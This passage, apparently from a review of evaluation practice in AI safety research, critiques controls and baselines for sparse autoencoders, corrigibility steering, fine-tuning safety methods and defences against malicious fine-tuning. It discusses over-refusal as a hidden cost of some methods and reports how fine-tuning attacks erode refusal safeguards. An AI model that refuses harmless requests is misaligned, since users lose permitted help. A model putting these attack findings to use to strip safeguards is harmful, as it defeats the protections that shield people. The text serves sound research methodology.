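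The controls still undermine the original inference. A decoder frozen at random directions scored 0.692 on probing, only 0.03 below the trained version, probably because some of its 73,728 features match any given topic by chance. Trained versions did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With three runs per version, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the versions are equal. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders.

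In an earlier experiment, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model's weights instead. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they reported that autoencoders trained on these random models produced features about as interpretable as those from trained models. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other interpretability researchers replied that the results were valid but that the automatic scoring method partly explained them.

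A simpler control is to try the same task without the autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that ordinary methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders at tasks such as finding spurious correlations in data. The evidence on steering is disputed. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions both the AxBench paper, which found that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, and a reply arguing that the autoencoders can do better.

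### Steering that worked on multiple-choice questions

Early evaluations of activation steering often used multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024), Pres, Ruis and colleagues tested whether steering's effects also appeared in ordinary conversation. They used published vectors for contrastive activation addition (CAA) on Llama-2-7B, including one meant to make the model corrigible, or willing to let people change it.

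In one example, the steered model was asked to authorize a change to its programming that would make its tone more formal. Given two options, it picked "Yes, I authorize this change". Without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization.

They also measured how likely the model was to produce prewritten answers, some of which showed the target behaviour and some of which did not. A good vector should make answers that show the behaviour more likely and the others less likely. The table shows the change in their normalized log-likelihood score, using the half of the answers on which the unsteered model did worst.

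| Vector | Answers with the target behaviour | Answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (ITI, a different steering method) | +0.06 | −0.07 |
| Corrigibility (CAA) | −0.001 | −0.04 |
| Short-sightedness (CAA) | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The short-sightedness vector made both kinds of answer less likely, which looks more like general disturbance than control. A paper that reported only the 0.02 gap between the two columns would make this look like a small success.

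The CAA developers had suggested that steering for sycophancy might reduce truthfulness. Pres and colleagues also tested this and found that the sycophancy vector had virtually no effect on the model's preference between true and false sentences. That result doesn't show whether the vector changed sycophancy.

Reading only the written answers can cause the opposite mistake, making an effective steering vector look inert. One model was steered towards short-sightedness and asked to choose between a car now and a better one in a year. It chose to wait, but the probability of the word "immediate" had risen to 0.39, level with "latter", the word it wrote. Another random sample could easily have given the short-sighted answer.

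The study is too small to settle how well CAA works. It used 50 prompts per behaviour, one layer and one strength for CAA, and answers written by GPT-4 that Llama might rarely produce. A vector that looks weak under those conditions might work at a higher strength. But the gap between test formats also appeared in the SteerCheck experiments of 2026.

### Whether a lower learning rate does as well

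Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, and researchers have proposed many methods to prevent this. To show that one works, a paper has to compare it with ordinary fine-tuning at sensible settings. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* notes that researchers usually run these experiments once, with fixed settings, and have generally not explored the learning rate.

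Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, supplied the missing baseline. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, and varied the learning rate, batch size and related settings. At low learning rates, they trained for longer so the model would still learn the task. They also tested rehearsal, which mixes safety examples into the training data, and A-GEM, which uses safety examples to adjust each training step. Their own method, EMA, keeps a running average of the weights, starting from the original model's, and needs no safety data.

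| Training method | Harmful compliance | Score on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual settings | 15.96% | 80.5% |
| Ordinary, best settings | 4.62% | 74.8% |
| Rehearsal with safety data | 4.81% | Not reported |
| A-GEM | 0.58% | 67.6% |
| EMA | 2.5–2.7% | 80.0% |

Rehearsal appears to prevent 11 harmful answers per hundred requests when compared with the usual settings, but it prevents none when compared with the best settings. The two rates in that second comparison correspond to 25 and 24 harmful answers out of 520, a difference of one prompt. Running rehearsal at the best settings too would show whether the safety data add any benefit there.

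Two special methods, A-GEM and EMA, still reduced harmful compliance more than better settings did on both Llama and Qwen2.5-3B. On Qwen2.5-3B, tuning the settings reduced it from 63.5% to 13.3%, while A-GEM reached 2.5% and EMA 3.1%.

The tuned baseline also lost 5.7 points on harmless prompts with Llama and 8.6 with Qwen, which suggests more over-refusal. A-GEM's score fell further on both models, so part of its apparent advantage may come from refusing more of everything. EMA kept nearly all of the original score on these two models, so it looks the most precise of the methods compared, though it lost about 4 points on Phi-3.

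Other evidence favours a lower learning rate. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rose to a plateau at rates above 0.00005, and suggested a more conservative rate as a simple precaution. Evidence for training on less data is weaker. In the same experiments, harmfulness peaked at 50 to 100 examples and then declined as the researchers added more. One earlier study reported slightly less harmfulness after five epochs than after one, while another reported more. An evaluator should therefore run ordinary fine-tuning at several learning rates and lengths, and compare models that have learned the new task equally well.

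### What the SafeTune library found

SafeTune is a software library that lets researchers run many of these methods under one evaluation. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) used it on 16 combinations of model and harmless training data. In 15 of them, the model refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. In the worst case, training Llama-3.2-3B on code lowered its average refusal rate on seven benchmarks from 78.1% to 13.6%.

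The researchers compared each method that acts during fine-tuning with an undefended run of the same number of steps. Seven of the methods (LookAhead, TAR, LISA, SPPFT, AsFT, Surgery and SAP) "barely exceed undefended SFT", meaning ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Their refusal rates stayed at or below 22% on other model families. Another method, SafeGrad, raised refusal to 89.0% on the Llama model trained on code, so the evaluation could detect a method that worked.

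This is close to a finding of no effect, but with only one run per method and one random seed, it can't distinguish a small effect from none. The result also covers only one training recipe, a single epoch of adapter training with fixed settings. *AsFT*, for example, is designed to keep weight changes close to a direction that preserves safety, and it may need different settings to do so. TAR was designed to resist people who deliberately remove safeguards, which is a different task.

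High-scoring methods need checking too. On Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, a method called Task Arithmetic raised the refusal rate to 96.7%, above the original model's 80.3%. That could be better safety or more over-refusal. SafeTune measures refusal of harmless requests separately but leaves those results out of its table comparing the methods. The utility scores did reveal a problem with another method, SCRUB, which reduced a model's mathematics score to zero.

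A case study of a medical assistant shows that the choice of safety benchmark can hide a method's weaknesses. RESTA, which edits weights after fine-tuning, raised refusals on HarmBench from 57.5% to 60.0% but lowered them on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, from 81.5% to 76.5%. It also reduced accuracy on medical questions from 50.6% to 46.5%. A paper that reported only the HarmBench result could have presented RESTA as a small improvement.

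### Defences that work only against a short attack

A defence against malicious fine-tuning is meant to keep a model safe after someone trains it on harmful data. If the attack used to test the defence is too weak, one that only delays the harm appears to prevent it.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports that an earlier re-evaluation overturned conclusions about two such defences, RepNoise and TAR, by changing details like the random seed, learning-rate schedule or prompt format. The paper itself continued the attack on six defences that had reduced harmfulness in an initial test, and their protection eroded as training went on. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that every earlier defence it tested failed under standard fine-tuning once the attacker could vary the learning rate.

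*TamperBench* (2026) partly defends the original papers, because several of these methods were designed for weaker attackers. It therefore also tests a shorter attack with less harmful data, and tunes the methods' settings against it. None of the methods withstood the full-strength attack. A method that works only against a weaker attacker can still be useful, as long as its paper states that limit.

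### How common these faults are

In the broadest count, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. Two of the 15 reviewers independently checked each paper for nine types of fault, then discussed any disagreements. Every paper had at least one fault, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the faults found.

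The most common fault was failing to identify the exact model, for example by leaving out its version or numerical precision. It affected 73.6% of the papers throughout and another 12.5% in part. When Evertz and colleagues ran the same attacks on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rates were 4.6% and 16.1%. If a provider switched versions between the before and after tests, an intervention that did nothing could appear to prevent most of the successful attacks or to more than triple them.

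The reviewers found that 47.2% of the papers applied findings from some models to others without enough evidence. They also found that test data had leaked into training, or probably had, in 65.2% of the papers. More than half of those cases were only likely, so that figure is less certain.

These percentages do not measure how often papers report an inert method as a clean one. The nine faults did not include a missing null control, a small target effect or unmeasured over-refusal, and about half the papers used language models for tasks such as finding software flaws instead of studying the models' own safety. The audit of compressed models did not measure that rate either, and the 2 in 48 figure from the backdoor papers covers one fault in one benchmark. The evidence justifies asking for controls, but it is not enough to estimate how many published safety methods are inert.

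### Recurring errors and the missing table entries

In most of these cases, one more entry in the results table would have exposed the problem.

| Error | Where it occurred | Entry that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a defence's general effect as the cost of removal | Backdoor defences | Accuracy change on a never-poisoned twin |
| Counting accuracy gains as zero | BackdoorBench's rating | The change with its plus or minus sign |
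| Using a test that random parts can nearly pass | Sparse autoencoders | Scores of a fully frozen version and of an edit that does nothing |
| Testing only multiple-choice answers | Corrigibility steering | The rate of the behaviour in written answers |
| Comparing with a badly tuned baseline | Rehearsal with safety data | Ordinary fine-tuning at its best learning rate |
| Stopping the attack early | Defences against malicious fine-tuning | Harmfulness after longer training and at other learning rates |
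| Reporting refusals of harmful requests alone | Comparison of methods in SafeTune | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Testing unlearning only at full precision | Unlearned news articles and novels | Memory scores of the 4-bit model and the 4-bit original |
| Combining the refusals of a guard and a model | Text-only guards | Number of requests the guard blocked |
| Calling a change negligible without a margin | Compressed models | The margin, the interval and the number of changed answers |
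| Leaving out the model version | Most of the 72 security papers | Exact version and numerical precision in both tests |
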